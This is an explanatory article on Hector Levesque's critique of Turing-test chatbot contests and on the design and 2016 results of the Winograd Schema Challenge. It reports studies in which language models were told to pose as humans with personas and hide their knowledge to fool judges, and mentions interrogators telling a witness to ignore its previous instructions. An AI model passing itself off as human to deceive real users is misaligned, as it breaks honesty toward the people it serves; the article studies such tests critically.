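# Hector Levesque's Critique of Chatbot Contests and the Winograd Schema Challenge

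## What did Levesque hold against chatbot contests?

Hector Levesque is a Canadian computer scientist at the University of Toronto. He works on knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that specifies in a formal language what a program should know and how it should reason about it. Between 2009 and 2014 he wrote several papers on how to tell whether a machine is intelligent. The usual test was a conversation in which the machine tries to pass for a person. Levesque thought such contests rewarded the wrong skills, and in 2011 he proposed replacing them with a multiple-choice test of pronoun reference that he called the Winograd Schema Challenge.

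### Conversation as a test

The idea of judging a machine by its conversation comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and must say which is which. If she cannot reliably tell, Turing saw no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, that figure was a forecast, not the criterion for passing.

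ELIZA, the first program to fool people in conversation, was much simpler than anything Turing had in mind. Joseph Weizenbaum described it in 1966. It matched patterns in what the user typed and filled in stock replies. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who says little except to keep the patient talking, and some users took it for a real therapist.

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established the Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on Turing's test, in 1990, and the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first round in November 1991. No program of the day had a chance in free conversation, so the museum planned to confine each program and each human participant to one topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays, and to give ten judges 14 minutes at every terminal, according to an account on the website Gigamonkeys. The organisers dropped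 the limit on topics in 1995. By the time Levesque wrote about the contest, judges had five minutes. Smaller prizes went every year to the most human-seeming entry, usually a chatterbot, a program built to keep up small talk. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that nobody ever won the grand prize for a robust pass and that the contest ended in 2020.

### Dodging the question

*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the fullest statement of the complaint. In a Turing test, an interrogator might ask a truly intelligent machine, "How tall are you?" The machine has no height, so it can either dodge the question or invent a person and answer as that person would. Intelligence is therefore not enough to pass, because the machine also needs a false identity. Levesque and his co-authors grant that this is a game and not really lying,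 but they hold that a machine should be able to show that it thinks without pretending to be somebody.

Levesque had made much the same point in a 2009 footnote in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* Convincing a Chinese speaker that you understand her Chinese is different from convincing her that you are a Chinese-speaking person, with all the life experience that would normally entail. He thought this distinction illustrated most clearly what was wrong with the Turing test.

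Levesque's second complaint was about conversation itself. People are very forgiving about what they accept as a reply, which is why ELIZA worked at all. Conversations in the Loebner Prize were more balanced than those with ELIZA, but Levesque and colleagues found in the transcripts "elaborate wordplay, puns, jokes, quotations, clever asides, emotional outbursts, points of order", and hardly ever a straight answer. A judge who gets no answer can only ask again, and five minutes is not enough to get past the jokes and canned small talk. A longer conversation would not settle the matter either, because two judges can read the same transcript and reach different verdicts.

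An organiser could address some of these faults by allowing an hour instead of five minutes and averaging over many judges. Programs would still have to pose as people, because the rules of the game require it.

Others had made similar criticisms before Levesque, some of them as participants in the contest. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the Harvard computer scientist Shieber (1993) concluded that the first Loebner Prize had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful outcome. He had asked the programmer of the winning entry which questions would have exposed it, and every question the programmer could think of was against the rules. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, later wrote an article about passing the Turing test by cheating. The University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* reproduces his verdict that the game relies solely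 on the ability to fool people, which can be very easy.

### Why he still judged by behaviour

Levesque still accepted Turing's basic idea that behaviour is what counts, and he agreed that typed English is a rich enough medium for showing it. The best-known argument against that view comes from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself in a room, receiving messages in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows a book of instructions to write replies in Chinese characters, and people outside cannot tell them from a native speaker's, even though nobody in the room understands Chinese. Some object that the man and the book together understand it. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

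Levesque objected in 2009 that everything depends on what is in the book. To show this, he replaced Chinese with arithmetic. A man who cannot add sits in a "Summation Room", receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and must return their sums. Book A lists all the answers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number; each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number; and so on for all twenty numbers. The man looks up the entry and copies it. Levesque accepts that this man is not adding, even if he has memorised the book.

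But Book A cannot exist. It would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ entries. (The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would mean 10¹²⁰ entries per atom.) In 2009, engineers could build a store of about 10²⁰ numbers at most, enough to cover only the sums of two ten-digit numbers. A partial book would not help, because one with 10²⁰ entries would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer for a random list.

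A different book, Book B, explains how to do the sums in a few pages. A ten-by-ten table gives the sum of any two digits. One procedure uses the table to add a digit to a running total, a second repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and a third takes the columns from right to left, writes down the last digit of each total and carries the rest. Children learn to add this way, and a man who memorised Book B would have learned to add too, whether or not he knew that the procedure had a name. Levesque then asks Searle why we should suppose that anyone could fake an unlimited conversation in Chinese, when even a short numerical message is too complex to answer by fakery.

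The arithmetic rules out the lookup table but is a weaker reply to Searle. Any procedure that reliably turns lists of numbers into their sums can reasonably be called addition, because addition is defined by its results. Searle disputes that understanding Chinese is also defined by its results, and Levesque admits that we can only "wave our hands" about the Chinese book itself. He relies on an analogy, and a defender of Searle can accept all its numbers and still reject the conclusion.

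The paper's discussion of small cases is the part most relevant to chatbot contests. If the room only had to add two ten-digit numbers, a big enough table would do, and someone could use it without knowing how to add. Levesque thinks restricted conversation is similar. A speaker who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" is indistinguishable from a fanatical baseball fan, but nothing interesting follows from that. Five minutes of banter with a chatterbot is also a small case. In 2009 he still thought that the failure of such cases to show understanding did not reflect directly on the unrestricted Turing test. Three years later he and his co-authors doubted that free conversation was the right way to test machines at all.

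### Explaining a behaviour and imitating it

Levesque returned to the subject in a 2013 lecture, later published in a journal. *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque, 2014) considers programs that achieve a good semblance of a behaviour with "cheap tricks", shortcuts that seem to have little to do with intelligence. Levesque rejects both the conclusion that intelligence is itself just a bag of tricks and the philosophers' view that behaviour is too weak a standard. In his view, the science of AI studies the behaviour itself, what it depends on and how it can be achieved, and a semblance does not help with that.

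An engineer may be content with a program whose output looks right often enough to be useful, but a scientist wants to know what sort of mechanism could produce the behaviour at all. Even if Book A in the Summation Room could somehow exist, it would give perfect sums without any insight into how anyone adds. Similarly, a programmer whose chatterbot wins a contest has learned something about what judges will accept, but very little about how people answer questions.

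Levesque judged by behaviour but also cared about inner workings, because they help explain behaviour. Levesque and colleagues give the example of a person reading quietly, who does nothing visible except move her eyes and turn pages. What she learns may affect her behaviour only much later, when someone asks her about it. A theory of her answers therefore has to include what went on while she was reading.

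### What fooled the judges

In June 2014, the year after the lecture, a chatbot named Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges at an event in London that it was human. It was a nearly perfect example of what Levesque was complaining about. Its programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges could attribute its ignorance to his age and its odd English to his nationality. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30 per cent of the judges, but Turing had given that figure as a prediction, not as the standard for passing.

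One publicity event is weak evidence, and Goostman was a chatterbot of the old kind. Controlled experiments with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict words, are a better check. The most careful are in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose first results circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then judged which one was human. The researchers instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked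 the program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models passed, and GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. In a repeat with 15-minute conversations, the newer GPT-5 seemed human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

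Two comparisons in these figures support Levesque by showing that the score does not follow competence very closely. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, by any ordinary measure, yet it scored no better. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or too rude for an AI.

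The judges' methods support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often cited linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, as the reason for a verdict. Verdicts were more accurate when judges cited how directly a witness handled questions or the witness's ignorance of things that an AI ought to know. The second cue is odd for a test of intelligence because it rewards a machine for hiding what it knows. In an interview for UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models".

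Jones and Bergen ask whether the models pass by cheap tricks, and they think tricks cannot fully explain it. In a three-party test, a program has to beat a real person in the same game, so seeming plausible is not enough. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the imitation is crude, but Levesque could agree that the imitation is superb and still ask what it is an imitation of. Jones and Bergen come close to his view when they suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly.

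### The case for conversation

Loebner did not accept that his contest was pointless. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, his answer to Shieber, he says that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test. Philosophers and AI researchers had discussed the test for decades, but nobody had tried to run one, so nobody had faced the practical questions it raises. In a letter to Salon (2003), he made the more modest claim that the test is one measure of intelligence among others. Later work supports the first defence fairly well. Jones and Bergen's controls, such as using ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention, address questions that arise only when someone holds the test.

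A stronger defence is that Levesque's complaint applies to bad judges and short games. A conversation can go anywhere, so a skilled interrogator can notice an evasion and press the witness on it. A fixed list of questions doesn't allow that, and Jones and Bergen count this freedom as an advantage over the usual AI benchmarks, on which a program may do well by memorising answers. Their data offer some support, since interrogators who typed nonsense or ordered the witness to ignore its previous instructions were right more often than others. However, Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, and participants who knew more about language models were no more accurate.

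So far, judges given more time have still failed to identify the program reliably. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They had predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on language did worse than chance, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. However, the judges asked only about five questions each on average, and the program was instructed to match the length of the human's answers, so the test fell somewhat short of the long interrogation that defenders have in mind.

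A better interrogator would probably have caught it, judging by *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected short written answers from people and from GPT-5 to questions about stories involving irony, deception and misunderstanding. A simple statistical classifier told the two sets of answers apart with about 92 per cent accuracy. Human judges did only a little better than guessing when they had to pick out the human answer, while GPT-5 did far better as a judge. So there are detectable differences, at least in single answers, that most people miss.

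But the classifier and GPT-5 found cues such as punctuation and typing errors. An interrogator who learned to use those cues would identify the machine without learning whether it had understood the stories. This skill makes the Turing test better at detecting machines, but Levesque never wanted the test for that purpose. Turing's imagined interrogator, who questions the witness closely about the wording of a sonnet and doesn't accept a joke as an answer, would be a stronger challenge to Levesque's critique. Levesque and colleagues concede that such a conversation is more demanding for a machine than their own test, but they preferred their test because it is harder to abuse.

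## How does a Winograd schema test work, and why was it expected to defeat tricks?

A program can still cheat on a test that involves no conversation. In his 2013 lecture, Levesque illustrated this with the yes-or-no question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" Most people have never considered this, but they can work out that the answer is no, because a steeplechase is a race in which horses jump hedges, and a crocodile has very short legs. A program can reach the same answer without using any information about legs or hedges, by searching for a record of a crocodile in a steeplechase and answering no when it finds none. This trick relies on the closed-world assumption, the rule that anything not on record is false. The rule works well for an airline timetable, where a flight missing from the list does not exist. But it gives the wrong answer for a gazelle, which could probably manage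 the jumps even though nobody has recorded one in a steeplechase.

Changing one word was enough to expose the trick. Every question in the Winograd Schema Challenge comes from a pair of sentences that differ by one word.

### Building a schema

The standard example is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. Levesque and colleagues list four features that make this a Winograd schema:

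1. The sentence mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two objects, two women or two groups.
2. A pronoun or possessive refers to one of them but would suit the other equally well.
3. The question asks which party the pronoun refers to, and offers both as answers.
4. The sentence contains a special word. When another word replaces it, the sentence still makes sense but the answer changes.

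The name honours Terry Winograd, who wrote the first well-known example while working on a program to understand English. His 1972 version reads, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The word "they" refers to the councilmen, but it refers to the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". According to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an annotated online list, the demonstrators were women in Winograd's earlier doctoral thesis. Winograd pointed out that a translator into French would have to know who "they" were, because the French word for "they" depends on gender.

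A contestant gets only one half of each schema, chosen at random, so a computer can assemble and mark the test without a judge. Levesque and colleagues thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing and would take a person about 25 minutes. To help researchers get started, they proposed publishing in advance the 500 or so words the questions would use.

Levesque and his colleagues also considered other formats. A captcha, in which the user reads a distorted number, separated people from programs well enough in 2012, but a program that read digits perfectly would have shown little about thinking in general. They preferred recognising textual entailment, in which the test-taker reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, and they described their own test as a variant of it. But they worried that "follows from" is a delicate notion. Most people who are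 told that someone has recovered Norway's most famous painting would agree that it was worth more than $1,000, although this does not strictly follow. A question about a pronoun avoids the problem, because the reader only has to say who or what the pronoun refers to.

### What the special word rules out

Programmers can exploit regularities in English prose. For instance, a pronoun refers more often to the subject of the preceding sentence than to its object, so a program that always picks the subject will often be right. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, show how a schema defeats this rule. A customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, and "he" is immediately taken to the emergency room or, in the other version, to the police station. A program following the rule picks the customer both times, which is right for the police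 station but wrong for the emergency room. To answer the emergency room version, a reader has to know that stabbing injures people and that injured people need treatment.

The two halves of a schema are identical except for the special word, so any clue that ignores that word gives the same answer in both. Since the correct answer switches, the clue is right in one half and wrong in the other. The organisers choose the half at random, so the clue's chance of success is exactly 50 per cent, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Combining a hundred such clues would not help, because the combination would also give the same answer to both halves.

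The pairing helps only the test's designer, and Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, called it a "crutch". The contestant sees one half of each pair, so the test looks like a series of difficult pronouns, but the pairing lets the designer be fairly sure that easy methods will fail on them.

This argument does not cover clues that use the special word itself, such as how often it appears near each of the two nouns in print. Levesque and colleagues guarded against these only with a rule that writers make each schema Google-proof, meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably give the answer. In one of their schemas, Joan thanks Susan for all the help "she" had "given" or, in the other version, "received". Swapping the words changes who "she" is, but the two words occur in very similar contexts, so they thought word counts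 would be of little use. In Winograd's example, they found it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could account for the change in the answer. They were judging by the statistics of 2012 and did not offer a proof.

They did check some schemas with a search engine. In one, Joe's uncle can still beat him at tennis even though "he" is 30 years older (or, in the other version, younger). A program might guess who "he" is by associating uncles with being older. In January 2011, Google reported 14.5 million pages for "uncle older" and 9.6 million for "uncle younger", but almost four times as many pages for "older" as for "younger". Relative to those totals, "uncle" appeared more often with "younger". According to the notes in the collection, readers should be very skeptical of such counts.

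### Too easy or too ambiguous

Even a pair with the right form can be a bad schema. Levesque and colleagues give a too-easy example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant," with "carcinogenic" as the alternate word. Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence and match the special word to the only noun it fits. Linguists call such a limit on what a word can apply to a selectional restriction.

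A weaker association can also give the answer away. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", either vehicle could be going fast, but people connect racecars with speed, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. Another remedy is to use two randomly chosen names, since nothing connects "Paul" or "George" with the special word.

They considered ambiguity the more troubling fault. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition," the winner must be Bill, but it is hard to find a replacement for "jealous" that makes Frank the winner. "Pleased" doesn't work, because Frank might be pleased for Bill. They solved this by making Bill a longtime rival and having Frank feel "vindicated" if Frank won or "crushed" if Bill did, although they admitted that this vocabulary might be too rich.

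A question can have an obvious answer even if another answer is possible. The councillors in some bizarre town, for example, might advocate violence and refuse the permit to make their point. Levesque and colleagues allowed questions with far-fetched readings as long as those readings would not occur to an untrained reader, whom they called "your Aunt Edna".

### Marking the test

The 2012 paper required a program to get close to 100 per cent, on the assumption that people would. In the 2013 lecture, Levesque added a scoring rule with a heavy penalty for errors:

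score = max(0, N − k·Wrong) / N

N is the number of questions, Wrong is the number of wrong answers, and k sets the size of the penalty. With 25 questions and k = 5, two errors give a score of (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6, and five errors give 0. A program that guessed would get about half the questions wrong and have roughly a 1 in 2,200 chance of scoring above 0.

People do not reach 100 per cent either. David Bender tested about 400 fluent English speakers, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, on the 143 schemas then in the collection. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that they answered 92.1 per cent of the questions correctly and took about 15 seconds over each. That is about two errors in 25 questions, so an average adult would score about 0.6 under Levesque's rule. A program that answered 80 per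 cent correctly would score zero. The rule is good at excluding lucky guessers but poor at measuring gradual progress, although Levesque and colleagues had counted the ability to measure such progress among the advantages of their test.

Some of the human errors came from faults in the questions. Isaak and Michael (2023) report in *Experience and Prediction* that Bender's participants averaged only 45 per cent on some schemas. Davis and colleagues then tried 89 new schemas on small groups of readers, mostly computer science students at New York University, and gave the two halves of each schema to different people. The averages were 92 and 93 per cent, very close to Bender's overall average. On three of the 178 halves, however, fewer than half the readers chose the intended answer, and Davis and colleagues remarked that calling those readers wrong would hardly be reasonable.

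Children did much worse. In *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences*, Isaak and Michael (2018) gave 100 of the questions to 126 pupils in Cyprus aged 11 to 15. Each pupil answered a quarter of them, and the average score was 60.77 per cent. Poor English does not seem to explain the result, because the nine native speakers averaged only 54.83 per cent. Isaak and Michael suggest that the pupils were too young to have the necessary knowledge. But the pupils took the test during a break between lessons, with a chocolate bar as the reward, and their scores were close enough to guessing that they may also have rushed. Levesque and colleagues had expected questions like the trophy one to suit anyone over ten, so this result gives at least some reason to doubt that the questions are easy for everyone.

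### Knowledge from outside the sentence

Levesque expected the test to require thought mainly because the sentences leave out what a reader needs to know. In the lecture, he demonstrated this with a schema in which a large ball crashes right through a table because "it" was made of steel or, in the other version, styrofoam. If the material is instead something called XYZZY, a reader who has never heard of XYZZY can only guess whether "it" is the ball or the table.

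Levesque then supplies four facts about XYZZY. It is a trademarked product of Dow Chemical; it is usually white, but there are green and blue varieties; it is 98 per cent air, which makes it light and buoyant; and a Swedish inventor discovered it. Only the third fact helps, and it shows that the table was made of XYZZY. The material is styrofoam, and people find the original question easy because they already know something like the third fact.

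The experiment is good evidence that people depend on background knowledge here. It is less informative about machines, because it does not show how a program would have to store that knowledge, or whether it would have to reason with it in steps as a person might.

Levesque drew on a 1959 proposal by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, to give a program its knowledge as formal statements that it can reason with. In the ball and table example, such a program might combine a statement that styrofoam is weak with another that a heavy object can break through a weak one. Levesque and his colleagues thought this knowledge-based approach was the most likely way to pass the test, and they hoped the challenge would encourage new research on it.

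In the lecture, Levesque named two hurdles for the approach that he considered very serious. The first was that people learn much of what they know through language, but seem to need a great deal of knowledge to understand language. The second was that even a child's knowledge involves causes, uncertainty, things that might have happened but didn't, and what other people believe and want, and formal reasoning about all this seems to demand far too much computation. He suggested starting small, by studying how a simple store of knowledge could help a program understand simple text, and how the program could use that text to build a slightly bigger store.

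Levesque didn't promise that this would work. He warned against what he called "serial silver bulletism", the habit of expecting one technique to solve AI while dismissing earlier hopes of the same kind as naive. Researchers had believed in automated theorem proving, then in expert systems (programs that apply rules obtained from specialists), then in robots that react directly to their surroundings, and by 2013 in learning from large amounts of data. He aimed the warning partly at the last of these, but he also included theorem provers and expert systems, which come from his own tradition of formal reasoning.

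### What a pass would mean

Levesque and colleagues considered two claims about a program that answers a series of these questions correctly. The stronger claim is that the program is very probably thinking, in the full sense in which people think. The weaker claim is that it is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They settled for the weaker claim because the stronger one would have committed them to a philosophical position about what thinking is, which Turing had also tried to avoid.

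If only behaviour counts, how a program passes should be irrelevant. Levesque and colleagues accept this at one point, describing the challenge as "agnostic" between formal knowledge and statistics and writing "so be it" if statistical methods turn out to work better. A page later, though, they write that systems which use statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, do not conform to the spirit of the test.

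The two passages can be partly reconciled. A program might use statistics to gather common-sense knowledge from text and then reason with it, which nobody would object to. But the agnostic passage also allows a program to learn patterns in what pronouns refer to, and that sounds much like statistics alone. The paper does not explain what the organisers should conclude if such a program got nearly everything right. The question did not seem urgent, because statistical methods were not expected to get that far.

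Davis wrote more explicitly in 2015 that he would be disappointed if a purely statistical program could handle difficult pronouns in general, but would give it the prize. He thought this extremely unlikely, but if statistics were enough for pronouns, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence generally. This is bolder than the 2012 claim because it treats pronouns as a fair sample of the problems that seem to need deep knowledge. In the same note, however, he reported that he could write schemas about big and small or high and low, but had never managed to write one that required a sophisticated understanding of shape.

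### Three schemas an hour

Levesque and colleagues had expected the questions to be fairly easy to write, estimating that a set of about 100 would take a week or two. Davis wrote most of the published schemas in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month. Kocijan and colleagues report that he could reliably produce three schemas an hour, and almost never more. That pace was adequate for a single test but too slow for the large collections that other researchers later asked for.

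Much of the difficulty of writing schemas came from English usage. If a sentence says that a trophy won't go into a suitcase because "the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small", readers can't be expected to take "it" as the suitcase, even though no other reading makes sense. Winograd's own example also depends on its wording. In the passive version, "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators. The answer changes even though readers know the same things about councils and demonstrators. Background knowledge therefore doesn't decide the answer alone, and a schema writer has to find a wording that lets readers apply it in both versions of the sentence.

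Davis kept a web page called *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*. One example was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish," with "worthless" as the alternate word. It failed because "foolish mistakes" is a common phrase that a search engine would find. Another was about scientists studying deep-water fish that were not "known" until recently. Davis could not find an alternate word that pointed to the scientists without ruling out the fish. He also removed a schema about taking a flower pot out to a garage full of tools from the published collection, after readers complained that a garage full of tools is not much more plausible than a flower pot full of tools.

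Testing on readers reduced the supply further, because a schema is usable only if readers agree on the answers to both halves. For 62 of the 89 schemas that Davis and colleagues tested in 2016, at most one of nine readers dissented on each half. By then Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, had offered to sponsor a regular competition, which would need new questions each time. Morgenstern and colleagues wrote that creating schemas took "creativity and inspiration", and that producing a new set every year or two would be too much work.

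## What happened when the contest was held in 2016?

Researchers in common-sense reasoning chose Levesque's test as a benchmark for their field at their biennial symposium in Cyprus in May 2013. Charles Ortiz, who led an AI laboratory at Nuance Communications and became one of the contest's organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that fields such as computer vision had shared challenge problems for measuring progress, while his had none. Ortiz persuaded Nuance to fund the prize, and in July 2014 the company announced a yearly competition with a grand prize of $25,000.

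Nuance had a commercial reason to sponsor the contest. It was developing personal assistants similar to Siri and wanted them to hold a conversation instead of answering one question at a time. Ortiz thought this would require common sense.

The company set the first deadline for October 2015. The organisers moved the contest to February 2016, at a conference in Phoenix, and Morgenstern and colleagues warned that they would delay it further if nobody entered. The contest took place in New York on 11 July 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

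### The rules

The organisers planned two rounds of 60 questions each. The first used pronoun disambiguation problems, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, usually in a passage of published prose, and have no twin sentence. A program that answered at least 90 per cent correctly would go on to a second round, made up of halves of Winograd schemas. To win the $25,000 prize, it had to score at least 90 per cent again and come close to the human score. Commonsense Reasoning, the research group that ran the contest, also offered $1,000, $750 and $500 to the three best programs that scored above 65 per cent in the first round.

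The *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Competition Rules* allowed five minutes of computing time per question. Programs could consult Google over a monitored connection, but if a program that used Google qualified for a prize, the organisers would run it again at an undisclosed time to check that it got similar results. The rules left out Levesque's proposed penalty for wrong answers and counted an unanswered question as an error, so guessing could only help a program's score.

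Prize-winners had three weeks to submit a paper explaining their algorithms and where their program's knowledge came from. If the paper could not plausibly account for the program's success, the team had to show that the program worked as described. This was a good safeguard against fraud, but a team could still win with a superficial trick if it described the trick honestly. In 2013 Ortiz and others had suggested requiring programs to explain each choice of referent. The organisers decided against this because, as Kocijan and colleagues recall, they had no clear way to mark the explanations.

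### Why the first round used ordinary prose

One of the pronoun problems came from the children's book *Sylvester and the Magic Pebble*: "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." The program had to determine whether the last "it" referred to the donkey, the leg or the wart.

The organisers chose such passages mainly to save schemas. They had promised to publish the questions after each round, so they could use a schema only once. A qualifying round of questions that were easier to produce would keep the schemas for programs with a real chance of winning. Morgenstern and colleagues then found two other advantages. Translation programs have to deal with ambiguous pronouns in real prose, whereas schemas hardly ever occur outside a test. Passages by many authors might also draw on kinds of common sense that a few schema writers would not think of. Kocijan and colleagues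 cite a scene from the novel *All-of-a-Kind Family* in which Mama sits down beside the weeping Sarah and "she" strokes "her" hair. To work out whose hair it is, a reader has to know something about how parents comfort children, and none of the published schemas drew on knowledge like that.

The disadvantage was that these problems had no special word, so nothing guaranteed that a rule based only on sentence structure would fail on them. The organisers therefore tried to pick passages whose structure did not give away the answer.

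They also checked that people could answer the questions. Davis and colleagues collected 108 pronoun problems from 66 passages and changed the characters' names so that readers would not recognise the books. Twenty-one people took part in tests of these problems and the new schemas, and 91 per cent of their answers matched the intended ones. On the pronoun problems alone, native English speakers averaged 95 per cent and the others 88 per cent. For the contest, the organisers picked 60 problems on which at least 16 of 19 readers had agreed. Agreement on those 60 was almost 97 per cent, but this overstates how well new readers would do, because the organisers chose them partly for that agreement. They considered 90 per cent a conservative standard for near-human performance.

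### Six entries from four teams

The scores in the table below come from *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz. Unexpected punctuation in the input file caused errors in the three programs from Quan Liu's team at the University of Science and Technology of China, so the organisers also scored those programs on a corrected file.

| Entry | Method | Correct out of 60 | Score | Score on corrected file |
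|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu (2) | Neural network with cause-and-effect pairs | 29 | 48% | 58% |
| Quan Liu (3) | Neural network with cause-and-effect pairs | 27 | 45% | 58% |
| Quan Liu (1) | Neural network with cause-and-effect pairs | 28 | 47% | 48% |
| Nicos Isaak | Knowledge extracted from the web, with a probabilistic engine | 29 | 48% | |
| Patrick Dhondt | Hand-written common-sense rules | 27 | 45% | |
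| Denis Robert | Logical inference | 19 | 32% | |

Dhondt puts his own total at 29 after a recount, because his program had left out two answers. Either way, nobody reached 65 per cent, so the organisers awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round. Under the scoring rule from Levesque's lecture, with a penalty of five for each error, every entry would have scored zero.

Liu's programs relied on pairs of events in which one tends to lead to the other, such as robbing someone and being arrested. Boguslavsky, Frolova and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge-Based Approach to Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain that the team extracted these pairs automatically from a large body of text. The system represented each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appeared, with the event pairs as extra constraints. It then used these numbers to judge which candidate suited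 the pronoun best. This is fairly close to the compromise that Levesque and his co-authors might have accepted, in which a program gathers common sense by statistical means, though comparing lists of numbers is not much like reasoning with common sense.

Liu's team had used only a small set of pairs at the contest. In *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016) they reported a later score of 66.7 per cent. That score would have won one of the smaller prizes, but by then the questions were public.

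Davis and colleagues calculated that a random guesser would get about 44 per cent of the full set of 108 problems right, rather than 50, because some had three or more possible answers. On 60 questions, that is about 26 correct answers, with a standard error of √(60 × 0.44 × 0.56) ≈ 3.8. Liu's 35 correct answers (58 per cent) are a little more than two standard errors above chance. One guesser would do that well slightly less than 2 per cent of the time, but the best of six independent guessers would do so about 10 per cent of the time. The contest therefore gives only modest evidence that the best program was doing more than guessing, and no evidence that the other teams' programs were.

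Kocijan and colleagues blame the other teams' poor results on narrow preparation. Most of these teams' programs used explicit knowledge, the approach Levesque had thought most likely to succeed, but they contained only the facts needed for the examples already published. Robert's program did worse than chance, largely because, according to Dhondt, it was designed for questions with only two possible answers.

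### Grammar or common sense?

Dhondt, an independent programmer from the Netherlands, had practised on the published schemas. Three weeks before the deadline, when he was about to submit his program, the organisers announced the new format. They had already explained it in a magazine article but had not put it on the website. Some programmers withdrew, and American university teams that had reported scores above 70 per cent on schemas never entered. The results therefore don't reliably show what the best programs of 2016 could do.

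Afterwards Dhondt reviewed his program's answers. When none of its common-sense rules applied, it fell back on grammar and continuity, for example assuming that a pronoun in an active role refers to the last noun in an active role. These fallback rules produced 21 of the program's 29 correct answers. He then switched off every common-sense rule except continuity and ran the test again. The program still got 29 right, though the correct answers were more randomly distributed and often reached for the wrong reasons.

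Dhondt concluded that most of his success came from the conventional way novelists write, and that his common-sense rules had still helped by catching exceptions. The second claim is hard to support when the total did not change. The first also needs qualification, because 29 out of 60 is only about three more than guessing would get. If continuity alone gets a program no further than that, the organisers did reasonably well at avoiding passages with structural clues.

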